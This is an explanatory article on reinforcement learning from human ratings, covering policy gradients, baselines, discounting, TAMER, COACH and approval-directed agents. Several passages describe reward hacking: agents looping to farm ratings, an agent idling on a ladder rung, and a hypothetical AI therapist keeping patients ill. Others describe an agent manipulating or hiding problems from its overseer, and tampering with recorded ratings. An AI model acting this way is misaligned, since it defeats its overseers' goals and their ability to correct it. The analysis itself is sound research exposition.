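# Human ratings as rewards in reinforcement learning, and how the rated actions are sampled

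## How a human rating enters a policy gradient

Reinforcement learning is a family of machine-learning methods in which a program learns by trial. It acts, receives a number for how well it did, and changes its behaviour to get higher numbers later. In a board game, the rules determine the number. For many other tasks, such as giving helpful answers or moving a robot carefully, nobody can write down the formula, so researchers ask people to rate the behaviour instead. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the methods that turn raw language models into chatbots, traces the approach to such hard-to-specify problems. The approach became widely known with the release of ChatGPT.

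How the training algorithm should use a human rating depends on what the designers take the rating to mean and on how they picked the action that the person rated.

### States, actions and rewards

The learning program, or *agent*, starts in some *state*, which is everything about the situation that bears on its decision, such as the position on a board or the text of a conversation so far. It takes an *action* and receives a *reward*, which is a single number, and the state changes. The agent's *policy* is a rule with adjustable parameters that gives each possible action a probability in each state. In a language model, the parameters are the weights of the neural network.

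An action can bring rewards long after the agent takes it, so the usual goal is a sum over time:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much weight later rewards get. With γ = 0.9, a reward that arrives three steps after the action is multiplied by 0.729. With γ = 1, it counts in full. With γ = 0, each action is credited only with its immediate reward, and training this way is called myopic optimization.

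### The update

A policy gradient method adjusts the parameters, θ, a little after each rated action. In its simplest form, with a human rating in the place of the reward, the rule is

change in θ = α × rating × ∇ log π(a|s)

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in state s, and α is the learning rate, a small positive number that scales the step. The last factor is the gradient of the log-probability of the rated action, which statisticians call the *score function*. It gives the direction in parameter space that makes that action more likely. The update moves the parameters in that direction if the rating is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative, in proportion to the size of the rating.

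The logarithm corrects for how often the policy picks each action. Since ∇ log π equals ∇π divided by π, an action that the policy rarely picks gets a proportionally larger update each time it is picked. When the updates are averaged over actions sampled from the policy, the division cancels the frequency, leaving Σ rating × ∇π, the gradient of the expected rating. So the rule moves the policy towards higher average ratings, even though each step uses only one action.

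The code editor Cursor uses programmers' verdicts directly as rewards when it trains the model that suggests their next edit (Jain 2025, *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*). Programmers accept a suggestion by pressing the Tab key. The actual reward is more complicated, but in Jain's simplified version an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing the suggestion earns 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) on average, or p − 0.25. The policy therefore does best if it makes a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance exceeds 25 percent. According to the company's own figures, the resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28 percent higher acceptance rate.

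### Baselines and the advantage

The score function averages to zero under the policy. The proof takes two lines, with the sums running over all actions in one state:

Σ π(a|s) ∇ log π(a|s) = Σ ∇π(a|s)

= ∇ Σ π(a|s) = ∇1 = 0

In words, probabilities always add up to 1, so whatever raises some of them lowers the others by the same total.

If we subtract from every rating a quantity b that does not depend on the rated action, the expected update stays the same, because b is multiplied by the score function, whose average is zero. Such a quantity is called a *baseline*. It can differ from state to state, and it can even be random, as long as it is independent of the rated action given the state.

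A generous rater and a harsh one whose ratings differ by a constant therefore produce the same expected update. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) rely on this in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, where they put a trainer's feedback directly into the update. The feedback can include any offset that does not depend on the action, so a trainer can grow stricter as the learner improves without changing the expected update, provided the extra strictness lowers the ratings of all actions in a state equally.

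By the same lemma, rewards from before an action contribute nothing to its expected update and only add noise, so an algorithm can drop them (OpenAI's tutorial chapter *Part 3: Intro to Policy Optimization*).

The most natural baseline is the policy's average return from the state. Subtracting it gives the *advantage* of an action, which is how much better the action is than the policy's average behaviour in that state. The advantage is Q(s,a) − V(s), where Q is the expected discounted sum of rewards after taking a and then following the policy, and V is the average of Q over actions sampled from the policy. Because the advantage depends on the policy, a mediocre action's advantage changes from positive to negative as the agent goes from mostly doing worse than that action to mostly doing better.

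### Two actions and one parameter

An example with two actions illustrates all of this and is small enough to check by hand. Action A deserves a rating of 1 and action B a rating of 0. The agent's policy has a single parameter, the log-odds of B, which is the logarithm of the ratio of B's probability to A's. The log-odds start at 0, so B starts with probability 0.5. The learning rate is 1.

If p is the probability of B, the score function is 1 − p when the agent draws B and −p when it draws A. Here p = 0.5, so these values are 0.5 and −0.5. Drawing A, which is rated 1, gives an update of 1 × (−0.5) = −0.5, and drawing B, which is rated 0, gives 0 × 0.5 = 0. Each happens half the time, so the expected update is −0.25, which moves the policy away from B, the lower-rated action. For any p and any pair of ratings r_A and r_B, the expected update is p(1 − p)(r_B − r_A), so it depends on the ratings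 only through their difference.

Suppose the rater adds 10 to everything.

| Ratings of A and B | Update if A is drawn | Update if B is drawn | Expected update | Standard deviation of one sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| 11 and 10 | −5.5 | +5.0 | −0.25 | 5.25 |
| 11 and 10, baseline 10.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |

The expected update does not change, but the standard deviation of a single sample rises 21-fold, and averaging it back down to 0.25 would take 441 ratings instead of one. This matters because the agent updates on samples rather than on the expectation. One unlucky draw of B moves the log-odds to +5 and B's probability to 0.993. The expected update from there is only about −0.007, so the agent would take a long time to recover.

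In this example, a baseline of 10.5, the mean rating, removes the spread entirely. But *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) shows that the mean is the best constant baseline only when the rating is uncorrelated with the squared size of the score function. In language models, longer replies tend to have larger score functions and different rewards, so the mean may be far from optimal.

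Nobody knows the mean rating in advance, so a common solution is to draw several actions in the same state and subtract from each rating the average of the others. With two draws in the example, a pair of As or a pair of Bs gives no update, and a mixed pair gives −0.5. Half of all pairs are mixed, so the average is again −0.25, and the extra 10 cancels within each pair.

### When the samples come from another policy

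The zero average holds only if the policy being trained also produced the samples, and often it did not. After every update, the available data come from the previous version, and according to Jain, Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect fresh data. Han and Hu add a less obvious cause. Many systems generate text with one piece of software and compute gradients with another, and the two can give slightly different probabilities from identical parameters.

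The standard correction multiplies each sample by an *importance weight*, the probability of the action under the intended policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced it. Suppose the samples in the example came from an older policy that chose B with probability 0.8. Without weights, the average update is −0.1 when A is rated 1 and B is rated 0. When the ratings are 11 and 10, it is +2.9, which trains the agent towards B, the worse action. The weights are 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for A and 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for B, and they bring both averages back to −0.25.

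Large weights make training unstable, so engineers usually cap them, but capping makes the update depend again on how generous the rater is. With a cap of 2 in the example, the average update is −0.2 for the plain ratings and +0.3 for the shifted ones. Han and Hu propose instead to estimate the covariance between the rating and the weighted score function, which is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. This estimate is slightly biased, but it doesn't depend on the rater's generosity and is −0.21 in both cases.

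### One round of training with a human

With a person in the loop, a round of training has five steps, and the designers make a different choice at each.

1. The agent acts. It draws an action from its policy and carries it out, which makes this the *taken action*. The designers decide which version of the policy acts and how often it tries something unusual.

2. The system chooses what to ask about. The action or output that the rater will score is the *query*. Most systems simply ask about the taken action. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, draw the query separately from the same policy, so that the person may be scoring something the agent did not do.

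3. The person gives a rating. Here the designers decide whether raters should judge only what just happened or the overall merit of the action, expected consequences included. A rating of overall merit is an *approval*. They also decide whether the rater sees the outcome first. Even reaction time needs a decision: MacGlashan and colleagues put the usual delay at 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, while their robot made a new decision every 33 milliseconds, so between 6 and 24 decisions go by before the feedback arrives. Their algorithm credits the feedback to an action a fixed number of steps back.

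4. The system records the rating. The number in the log need not be the number that the person would properly give. Uesato and colleagues use separate symbols for the two, because an agent that can influence the recording can profit from the gap. The designers also choose how to turn a verdict into a number, as Cursor did with 0.75 and −0.25, and whether the number goes directly into the update or into the training data of a reward model, a learned function that predicts ratings.

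5. The algorithm updates the policy. The discount factor, the baseline and the importance weights all enter here. So does the choice of which quantities the software treats as constants when it computes derivatives, an instruction that programmers call a stop-gradient.

In one possible plain round of the two-action example, the agent takes A, the system asks the person to rate A, the person answers 1, and the log records 1. The log-odds of B then fall by 0.5, which lowers B's probability from 0.5 to about 0.38.

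### When a whole reply is one action

A chatbot writes its reply in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but the rating arrives only when the reply is complete. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) therefore argue in *Back to Basics* that it is better to treat the entire reply as a single action, with the user's prompt as the state, than to treat each token as an action. They compared simple policy gradient methods with proximal policy optimization, a more elaborate algorithm that works token by token and learns to estimate the value of unfinished text. On Llama and Pythia models, in dialogue and summarization, the basic policy gradient's win rate was 3.2 to 20.3 percentage points higher. Those models had already been trained extensively, which keeps the updates fairly stable, so the result does not carry over to agents trained from scratch.

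If each token counts as an action, the discount factor γ has to be 1, and Lambert reports that this is the practice. The log-probability of a reply is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so with γ = 1 every token gets the same rating and the plain update is the same as for the whole reply. With γ = 0.99, the first token of a 500-token reply would get less than 1 percent of the rating, and with γ = 0 only the final token would get any of it.

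Single-reply training has no later ratings, so there is no need to decide how much they should count. That decision is needed when a conversation has several rated turns or an agent takes a series of steps with tools, because a rating at the third turn may depend partly on what the agent did at the first. Treating a reply as one action also has a drawback. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that methods that model the separate steps can spread the reward over the parts of a trajectory that recur in preferred behaviour, which a single number for the whole trajectory cannot do directly.

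### Four views of a rating

None of this arithmetic settles what the person meant by the number. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, a survey of the field, found researchers equating human feedback with several different quantities. They also cite experiments with simulated feedback in which the algorithms' convergence depended critically on whether the feedback matched the assumed meaning. Four views matter most for the choice of update:

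- A rating is a reward like any other, and the agent should maximize the sum of its ratings over time.
- A rating is a verdict on one action that already takes the consequences into account, so the agent should maximize each rating on its own.
- A rating is a piece of data about what people want, from which a reward model learns to score behaviour that nobody has rated.
- A rating is an answer to a question about an action sampled separately from the one taken, and the update should change the probability of the action in the question.

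## Ratings as a reward to be added up over time

The simplest way to use human ratings is to treat them as rewards and train the agent to maximize their total over time. The update is the same as in the previous section, except that the algorithm multiplies an action's score function by the discounted sum of that action's rating and all later ones, rather than by that action's rating alone.

The rater then doesn't have to foresee where a step will lead. If it leads to trouble ten steps later, the bad rating given then also counts against the earlier step, because it is part of the sum. Programmers can use standard reinforcement learning algorithms unchanged. The ratings can also specify the goal without specifying the route. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) gives the example of a reward of 0 for the step that reaches the goal and −1 for every other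 step. The best policy under these rewards is to take the shortest route, even if the rater doesn't know it. If that route is blocked, the next shortest becomes the best under the same rewards. A rater who has to approve each step separately can only teach a route they already know.

### Cobot

Isbell, Shelton and colleagues (2000), in *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent*, tried this in public with Cobot, a program that took part in conversations in LambdaMOO, a text-based online world. Every few minutes Cobot picked one of nine actions, such as proposing a topic, introducing two users to each other, starting a word game called a roll call, or staying silent. Users could type commands to reward or punish it, and a virtual hug or spank counted as a weaker signal. The algorithm, a variant of policy gradient, credited the feedback to Cobot's latest action and passed some of it back to earlier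 ones. It learned separately for each user and combined the results for the users in the room, so that no single user could dominate.

In five months Cobot took 63,123 actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users. Most users gave too little feedback to teach it anything, but it learned the preferences of those who persisted. User M, who gave feedback 594 times, liked roll calls, and Cobot's policy for that user came to choose them with probability 0.99. User S preferred remarks about the social scene, and the probability of choosing those rose from 0.11, its value under random choice, to 0.38.

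Yet Cobot's average reward fell over the five months. Isbell and colleagues say this happened because people got bored with actions they had enjoyed at first, and because satisfied users stopped giving feedback. Users M and S both rated Cobot less often as its behaviour came to match their wishes. For these two users, the total that the algorithm was supposed to maximize fell as Cobot got better, which would not happen in a game that awards the same points every time the player scores.

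### Sophie's Kitchen

*Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz and Breazeal, 2006) examined how people use a reward signal to teach. Volunteers trained a simulated robot to do a cooking task in a video game called Sophie's Kitchen. They used rewards to comment on what the robot had done, but also to guide what it should do next. An algorithm that credits a reward meant as guidance to the robot's latest action can strengthen the wrong action. Thomaz and Breazeal therefore changed the robot so that it could take guidance, and in a second user study its learning improved significantly on several measures.

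The trainers were also generous with positive rewards. According to Knox and Stone, 16 of 18 trainers in a Sophie's Kitchen experiment gave more positive than negative rewards in the first quarter of the session, when the robot generally performed worst. Over the whole experiment, 69.8 percent of rewards were positive. Knox and Stone found the same pattern among 46 people who had trained agents to play Tetris or drive a car up a hill, of whom 45 gave more positive than negative reward and one gave equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents could not clear ten lines in a game gave more reward than punishment. These 46 people used TAMER, a method described in the next section that is based only on immediate ratings, so their generosity did no visible harm.

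A generous rater also did no harm in the previous section, where adding 10 to every rating left the expected update unchanged. But that proof requires the added amount to be independent of the action. When the algorithm adds up ratings over a task that ends, an action that prolongs the task brings in more ratings, and each extra rating from a generous rater increases the total.

### Positive reward cycles

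Suppose a trainer wants an agent to walk to a goal four steps away, where the task ends. The trainer gives +1 for each step towards the goal and −0.5 for each step back. An agent that walks straight there earns 1 + γ + γ² + γ³. An agent that steps forward and back forever earns 1 − 0.5γ in each two-step loop, for a total of (1 − 0.5γ)/(1 − γ²). At γ = 0.9, walking straight earns more than looping (3.44 against 2.89), but at γ = 0.99, looping earns more (about 25.4 against 3.94).

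A value of 0.9 isn't necessarily safe, because the agent can also walk three steps and then go back and forth just short of the goal.

| Discount factor | Walk straight to the goal | Loop from the start | Walk three steps, then loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.53 | 1.27 | 2.32 |
| 0.9 | 3.44 | 2.89 | 4.24 |
| 0.99 | 3.94 | 25.4 | 26.9 |

With these ratings, walking straight to the goal is the best policy only if the discount factor γ is below about 0.82. At γ = 0.99, the goal would need a bonus of nearly 24 points to make finishing better than looping. At γ = 1, no bonus is large enough, because the loop's total reward is infinite. Knox and Stone call this the problem of *positive circuits*.

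### Discounting, and whether the task ends

To see whether real trainers produce such loops, Knox and Stone used models of the ratings given by 19 people who had trained the hill-driving agent. They trained new agents to maximize the predicted ratings under various discount factors. With γ = 1, all 19 agents did as badly as the task allowed, and with γ = 0.99, 18 did. For 16 of the 19 models, every discount factor that led to the worst possible driving earned more predicted reward than any that led to better driving.

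The people whose ratings were used for those models had only seen agents with γ = 0, so they had no chance to notice a loop and punish it. In the next experiment, 42 people recruited online each trained a simulated robot to reach a goal in a grid of 30 cells, with a discount factor of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. These trainers did adapt. All of them gave mostly positive rewards at γ = 0, while most gave mostly negative ones at 0.99 and 1. Success still fell as the discount factor rose, and 35 of the 42 reward models contained at least one loop with a positive total. The groups had only 7 to 10 people each, but the difference between γ = 0 and γ = 1 is hard to attribute to chance (p = 0.0006).

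Knox and Stone then repeated the experiment, but reaching the goal now sent the robot back to the start instead of ending the task. In the four-step example, an agent that keeps walking to the goal would earn +1 on every step forever. Its discounted total would be 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99, far more than either loop earns. Adding a constant to all ratings is harmless again, because every policy now receives the same number of ratings. Among the 107 trainers in this experiment, success rates were similar for all discount factors below 1, and the highest was at 0.99.

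This experiment also gave evidence that robots can learn a goal as well as a route when they add up ratings over time. Knox and Stone placed the robots that had learned the task in ten cells off the usual path. With γ = 0.99, 18 of 19 reached the goal from all ten, although some robots may have had more experience of these cells than others. When Knox and Stone blocked the usual path, 9 of the 19 found a detour that nobody had taught them, a modest achievement in a small grid. Only 1 of 14 found one with γ = 0.9, and none did with a lower discount factor.

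The grid was small enough for the software to recompute the value of every cell about 40 times per step, which is impossible in a large problem. Knox and Stone therefore also tested an algorithm that mostly updates the cells near the robot, as many common algorithms do. The median number of steps to first reach the goal rose from 70 to 250. They suspect that generosity was again the cause. All values start at zero and positive ratings raise the values of cells that the robot has already visited, so it keeps going back to them. They recommended using only the immediate rating in practical applications and left long-term sums to further research.

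### Mistaking value for reward

A +1 for a step towards the goal is already a judgement about the future, since the step is good only because of where it leads. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, worked out what can happen when an algorithm treats such judgements as immediate rewards. They distinguish the reward r of a state, which is how good it is to be there, from its value V, which also counts the rewards that the agent can expect afterwards if it acts optimally. A proxy reward r̂ *conflates* the two if

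c r̂ + k = (1 − β) r + β V

for some constants c > 0 and k and some β above 0 and at most 1. The number β is the degree of conflation.

The example has three states. In the common state, with reward 0, the agent can try to move on, and each attempt succeeds with a small probability ε. If an attempt succeeds, the agent reaches a stepping-stone state with reward −1. From there it can stay or move to the goal, which has a large reward M and leads straight back to the common state. The best policy is always to move on.

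With ε = 0.01 and M = 100, this policy earns an average of 0.97 per step, because the agent spends 98 percent of its time in the common state. Suppose the rater gives the stepping stone +1 instead of −1, in recognition of the progress. An agent that stays there then collects an average rating of 1 per step, compared with 0.99 for one that keeps moving on. Training therefore favours staying, which earns a true average reward of −1, the worst possible. The rater's error is 2 points on a scale that goes up to 100, so a β of just over 0.02 is enough to satisfy the definition. Marklund and colleagues prove that the same thing happens for any fixed β above zero once M is large enough and ε small enough.

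The task in this example never ends, so Knox and Stone's change to the grid world would not help. That change works when the next attempt can begin promptly. In the four-step example, looping averages 0.25 per step. If the agent had to wait more than 12 unrated steps after each arrival, looping would again have the higher average.

Marklund and colleagues expect problems whenever an agent can only rarely visit the most rewarding states but can freely return to states that are merely promising. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent has to climb a ladder to reach a key. Agents that learned from a model of human preferences climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for patients with obsessive compulsive disorder, who learn to resist their compulsions for increasingly long periods. If short periods of abstention earn reward and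 a cured patient leaves, the therapist earns the most reward by inducing short abstentions forever. But their theorem about slight conflation covers only the three-state example, and they consider their definition too strict to hold exactly in real settings.

### Remedies

Knox and Stone doubt that asking raters to score only what has just happened will always be enough. They think designers should fit the algorithm to the way people rate. Sophie's Kitchen gives some support for this view, because trainers there used rewards to steer the robot's next move.

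In practice, researchers lowered the discount factor. Knox and Stone found that Cobot used 0.7 and the Sophie's Kitchen experiment 0.75, whereas values below 0.9 are rare when a program computes the reward. At 0.75, a rating ten steps later counts for less than 6 percent of an immediate one. This removes the incentive to repeat many loops, but it also gives up most of the long-range planning that makes the view attractive. It's unclear which value would be right. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) points out that nobody can observe how a rater discounts the future, and that a reward function inferred with a discount factor different from the rater's may not lead to the policies that are best by the rater's own standard.

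Using only negative ratings would also prevent positive loops. But the agent would then get the highest total reward by ending the task as fast as possible, and crashing the car often ends it sooner than reaching the destination.

Another option is to keep rewarding progress but make sure that loops gain nothing. Marklund and colleagues refer to a 1999 method by Andrew Ng and colleagues that assigns each state a potential Φ, such as minus the number of steps left to the goal, and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward for each step. In the discounted sum of these bonuses along a path, the intermediate terms cancel. The total depends only on where the agent started, so it can't change which policy is best. In the four-step example with γ near 1, the bonus is about +1 for a step forward and about −1 for a step back, so a trainer would have to subtract a whole point for a step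 back instead of half a point. Knox and Stone suspect that avoiding every positive loop would be very unnatural for a human trainer.

Software could also try to separate reward from value after people have given their feedback. Van Roy's lecture notes, *Reward Learning* (2025), describe a way to do this when people choose between two stretches of behaviour. The common method assumes that people compare the rewards within each stretch. The alternative assumes that they also consider the value of the state in which each stretch ends, and it fits a reward function and a value function to the choices together. Marklund and colleagues warn that perfect separation may be too difficult, and in their example a small amount of value left in the reward is enough to cause the worst outcome.

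Forward-looking ratings are safe to add up if each one measures how much worse an action is than the best one available, so that the best action gets 0 and every other action gets a negative number. Such a rating is the advantage measured against the optimal policy. With these ratings, no loop has a positive total, and the best policy remains the best. Marklund and colleagues credit this observation to Bradley Knox and colleagues (2024), who also found that agents did poorly in practice when the learned ratings were only approximately right. If the ratings are exact, adding them up is unnecessary, because the action with the highest immediate rating is already the best one.

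## Ratings as a verdict on a single action

A rating can also be a person's judgement of a single action, including its likely consequences. A trainer who sees a robot turn towards a staircase can give −1 for the turn, without waiting for the robot to fall. If all ratings work like this, the agent doesn't need to add up future ratings. It should take the action with the highest predicted rating, which is called myopic optimization. Such an agent can't gain by going round in circles to collect small rewards, but it depends on the rater to look ahead.

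### TAMER

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, built a system on this principle and named it TAMER, for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement. It contains a model Ĥ(s,a) that predicts the rating a person would give to action a in state s. At every time step, the program

1. reads the feedback h that the trainer has given since the last step,
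2. compares h with its prediction for the latest action and adjusts the model to shrink the error,
3. predicts a rating for each action available in the new state and takes the action with the highest prediction.

The second step is an ordinary regression of ratings on states and actions. The program skips it when h is 0, because the trainer may be distracted or may have left, satisfied with the result.

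In Tetris, the agent places less than one piece per second, so it is clear which action a rating refers to. When driving a car up a hill, the agent acts about every 0.15 seconds, and a rating could refer to any of several recent actions. TAMER therefore gives each recent action a share of the credit equal to the probability that the trainer was reacting to it. For the car, Knox and Stone assumed the trainer's reaction delay was equally likely to be anything from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds.

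Suppose a rating of +1 arrives just as a step ends. That step began 0.15 seconds ago, too recently for anyone to have reacted, so it gets no credit. The three steps before it get credits of 0.25, 0.375 and 0.375. If the model predicted ratings of 0.2, 0.4 and 0 for them, the prediction weighted by credit is 0.2 and the error is 0.8. With a step size of 0.5 and a separate entry for each state and action, the three predictions rise by 0.1, 0.15 and 0.15.

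TAMER never tries an action at random. Knox and Stone found that it doesn't need to, because a trainer who dislikes an action keeps punishing it until its predicted rating drops below another action's, and TAMER then tries that other action. This fails if the trainer doesn't know about the best action.

In Tetris and the car task, human ratings made learning faster but didn't improve the final result. Nine people trained TAMER to play Tetris, and by the third game their agents cleared 65.89 lines on average. Programs that learned from the game score alone cleared five lines or fewer by that point, although one of them reached 586,103 lines after 3,000 games. Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent further. With the car, TAMER beat a well-tuned autonomous learner for about five attempts, and then the other program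 caught up.

Deep TAMER, a version from 2018, uses a neural network in place of the original linear model and can work from screen images. Zhang and colleagues report that its agents learned to play an Atari bowling game better than the people who had trained them. This is possible because people can recognize a good throw that they couldn't make themselves.

Published descriptions differ on what TAMER's ratings represent. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) lists TAMER among the methods that treat feedback as a reward function. The same group's 2021 survey treats a rating as roughly Q, the long-run value of the action under the policy the trainer has in mind. The second interpretation explains how a short-sighted rule can produce far-sighted behaviour. If Ĥ approximates long-run value, the action with the highest predicted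 rating is also the best in the long run.

### Approval-directed agents

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed in 2014 that far more capable systems could work on the same principle. His *approval-directed agent* estimates how highly an overseer would rate each possible action after considering it at length, and takes the action with the highest estimate. It therefore predicts a judgement that the overseer may never make, whereas TAMER predicts the ratings that people give within about a second of seeing an action. Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, an essay on a reference website, defines the target as how good the human operator would consider the action "upon reflection".

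Christiano compared this design with agents that choose actions to reach a goal. To give a powerful agent a goal, someone has to define a standard for judging the entire future. An overseer who judges single actions only has to be good enough for the current agent, and designers can improve the overseer and the agent together. An agent with a wrong goal may also never correct it, whereas an approval-directed agent would change its own design if the overseer approved of the change.

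Christiano also expected errors to do less damage. If an apathetic overseer rates actions carelessly, the agent behaves half-heartedly and someone will probably notice, whereas an agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the problem.

The drawback is that the overseer's judgement limits the agent. An approval-directed chess program plays the moves that its overseer thinks are good, even if it could find better ones. Deep TAMER's bowling results are compatible with this limit, because it depends on how well people judge, and they may judge better than they play.

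The size of the ratings also matters. In one of Christiano's examples, an agent thinks that a bridge has a 1 percent chance of collapsing and that the overseer knows whether it will. If the overseer always gives 1 to the best action and 0 to all others, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour 0.01, so the agent crosses. If the overseer instead gives 1 to a safe crossing, 0 to a fatal one and 0.995 to the detour, the agent takes the detour, because the expected rating of crossing is still 0.99.

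Having the overseer judge single actions also matters, because an agent that searched through long sequences of actions for the one with the highest rating might find one that wins approval by manipulating the overseer. Even with single actions, the part of the agent that predicts ratings might pursue goals of its own to predict well. Christiano's answer was to choose the internal steps of the computation by approval too, down to the level where the program only follows instructions.

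Nobody could rate every action of a busy agent. Arbital's *Concrete approval-directed agents* describes a design in which 99 percent of proposed actions go ahead without review. For the other 1 percent, a second learner decides whether to challenge the proposal, and if it does, a human operator scores both the proposal and the challenge. In effect, the learners choose every action on the assumption that someone will score it. In two later training methods, decoupled approval and MONA, raters are also asked to consider an action's consequences.

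### Ratings that depend on the learner's habits

TAMER's model has no input for what the agent usually does, so it assumes that an action in a given state gets the same rating at the beginning of training as at the end. But Knox and Stone themselves conjectured that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves, and they chose a learning method that could adapt to changing ratings.

MacGlashan and colleagues tested the assumption by asking people recruited online to train a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without stepping on green ones. After every step, participants rated the dog on a slider from −50, labelled as a mild electric shock, to +50, for praise and treats. The dog's behaviour was preprogrammed. In the first two rounds, one group saw it walk through the green squares (bad), another saw it take a detour around them (mediocre), and a third saw it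 take the shortest permitted route (good). In the third round, all three groups saw the dog take the detour. The researchers compared how the groups rated the first step of that round, which was identical for all three.

| Behaviour in rounds 1 and 2 | Mean rating | Median | Standard deviation | Wilcoxon test against zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 | 22.2 | Z = 1.71, p < 0.05 (one-sided) |
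| Mediocre | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 | Z = −3.15, p < 0.01 (two-sided) |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 | Z = −2.33, p < 0.05 (one-sided) |

The three groups differed overall (p < 0.01). In pairwise comparisons, the group with the bad dog differed from each of the other two, which did not differ significantly from each other. People who had seen worse behavior praised the same step that the others punished. This is good evidence that people don't give each action a fixed rating, although it comes from one step of one simple task.

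### COACH

MacGlashan and colleagues concluded that human feedback resembles the advantage, which measures an action against the policy's average behaviour in the same state. They based the algorithm COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) on this idea. Celemin and Ruiz-del-Solar had published a different method called COACH in 2015, in which people tell the agent how to correct an action instead of scoring it.

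The derivation starts from a standard result for the gradient of long-run reward ρ:

∇ρ = Σₛ d(s) Σₐ ∇π(a|s) Q(s,a)

Here d(s) measures how often the agent visits state s, with later visits discounted. V(s) is a baseline, so subtracting it from Q(s,a) leaves the gradient unchanged and replaces Q(s,a) with the advantage A(s,a). If a person's rating f equals the advantage on average, the plain policy gradient update with f follows the gradient of ρ on average. The update maximizes long-run reward without using later ratings, because f already accounts for the action's later effects.

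In the usual *actor-critic* algorithm, an actor chooses actions and a critic learns V from experience. After each step, the critic computes r + γV(s′) − V(s), where s′ is the next state. The first two terms average to Q(s,a), so the whole expression averages to the advantage. In COACH, the person supplies this number, so the program needs no critic.

MacGlashan and colleagues show that COACH converges to a local optimum when the feedback f equals the action's advantage under the agent's current policy. A trainer would have to know that policy to give the exact advantage, but in practice trainers can only estimate it by watching the agent. The result also depends on what the ratings mean. If a trainer gives 1 for reaching a goal and 0 for every earlier step, f is an immediate reward, and the update strengthens only the last step.

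The advantage reproduces three strategies that MacGlashan and colleagues consider useful in training. Suppose a state offers a poor, a middling and a best action with long-run values of 0, 0.5 and 1, and the learner picks its usual action 90 percent of the time and each of the others 5 percent of the time. The advantages are then:

| Learner's usual action | Poor action | Middling action | Best action |
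|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | −0.075 | +0.425 | +0.925 |
| Middling | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Best | −0.925 | −0.425 | +0.075 |

In each row, a better action gets a higher rating, which MacGlashan and colleagues call differential feedback. The last column shows diminishing returns because praise for the best action fades once the learner has adopted it. The middling action gets praise while it is an improvement and punishment once the learner can do better. They call this strategy policy shaping, which is also the name of an unrelated algorithm.

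Ratings like these can cause TAMER to choose a worse action. If its model still predicts +0.425 for the middling action, based on ratings from early in training, and the rating of the best action has dropped to +0.075, the program goes back to the middling one.

COACH is much less sensitive to this question. In the two-action example, where A deserves a rating of 1 and B a rating of 0, suppose B's probability has fallen to 0.1. The advantages are +0.1 for A and −0.9 for B. Drawing A changes the log-odds of B by 0.1 × (−0.1) = −0.01, and drawing B changes them by −0.9 × 0.9 = −0.81, for an average of −0.09. With the fixed ratings of 1 and 0, the changes are −0.1 and 0, which also average −0.09. The fixed ratings are higher than the advantages by 0.9 for both actions, so the difference acts as a baseline and doesn't affect the average. Trainers using COACH can therefore rate by advantage but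 don't have to, provided that the agent samples its actions from the policy.

### Delay, and trials on a robot

Besides shifting each rating back by a fixed number of steps to allow for the trainer's reaction time, COACH uses an *eligibility trace* to pass some of the rating to still earlier actions. The trace e is a running sum of score functions that fades over time:

e ← λe + ∇ log π(a|s)

The algorithm multiplies the rating by e instead of by a single score function, so an action k steps before the target gets a fraction λᵏ of the credit.

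*Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (Poole and Lee, 2021) reviews attempts to take feedback directly from brain activity. Electrodes on the scalp can pick up a response to a mistake that starts with a negative peak 80 to 300 milliseconds after the event. Using this response would shorten the delay in feedback, but software has to extract it from a noisy recording.

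MacGlashan and colleagues tried COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. The robot chose one of five movements every 33 milliseconds. One of the researchers trained it with a game controller that gave ratings of −1, +1 or +4. For −1 and +1, λ was 0.95, so an action half a second before the target got slightly less than half the credit. For +4, λ was 0.9999, so an action two minutes before the target still got about 70 percent.

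The robot learned five behaviours in less than two minutes each. For one, the trainer borrowed a technique from animal training. The trainer first taught the robot to follow a pink ball, then used the ball to lead it to a cylinder and gave +4 for the whole sequence. Afterwards the robot went to the cylinder without the ball. TAMER learned the three simpler behaviours but neither of the two that required combining earlier lessons.

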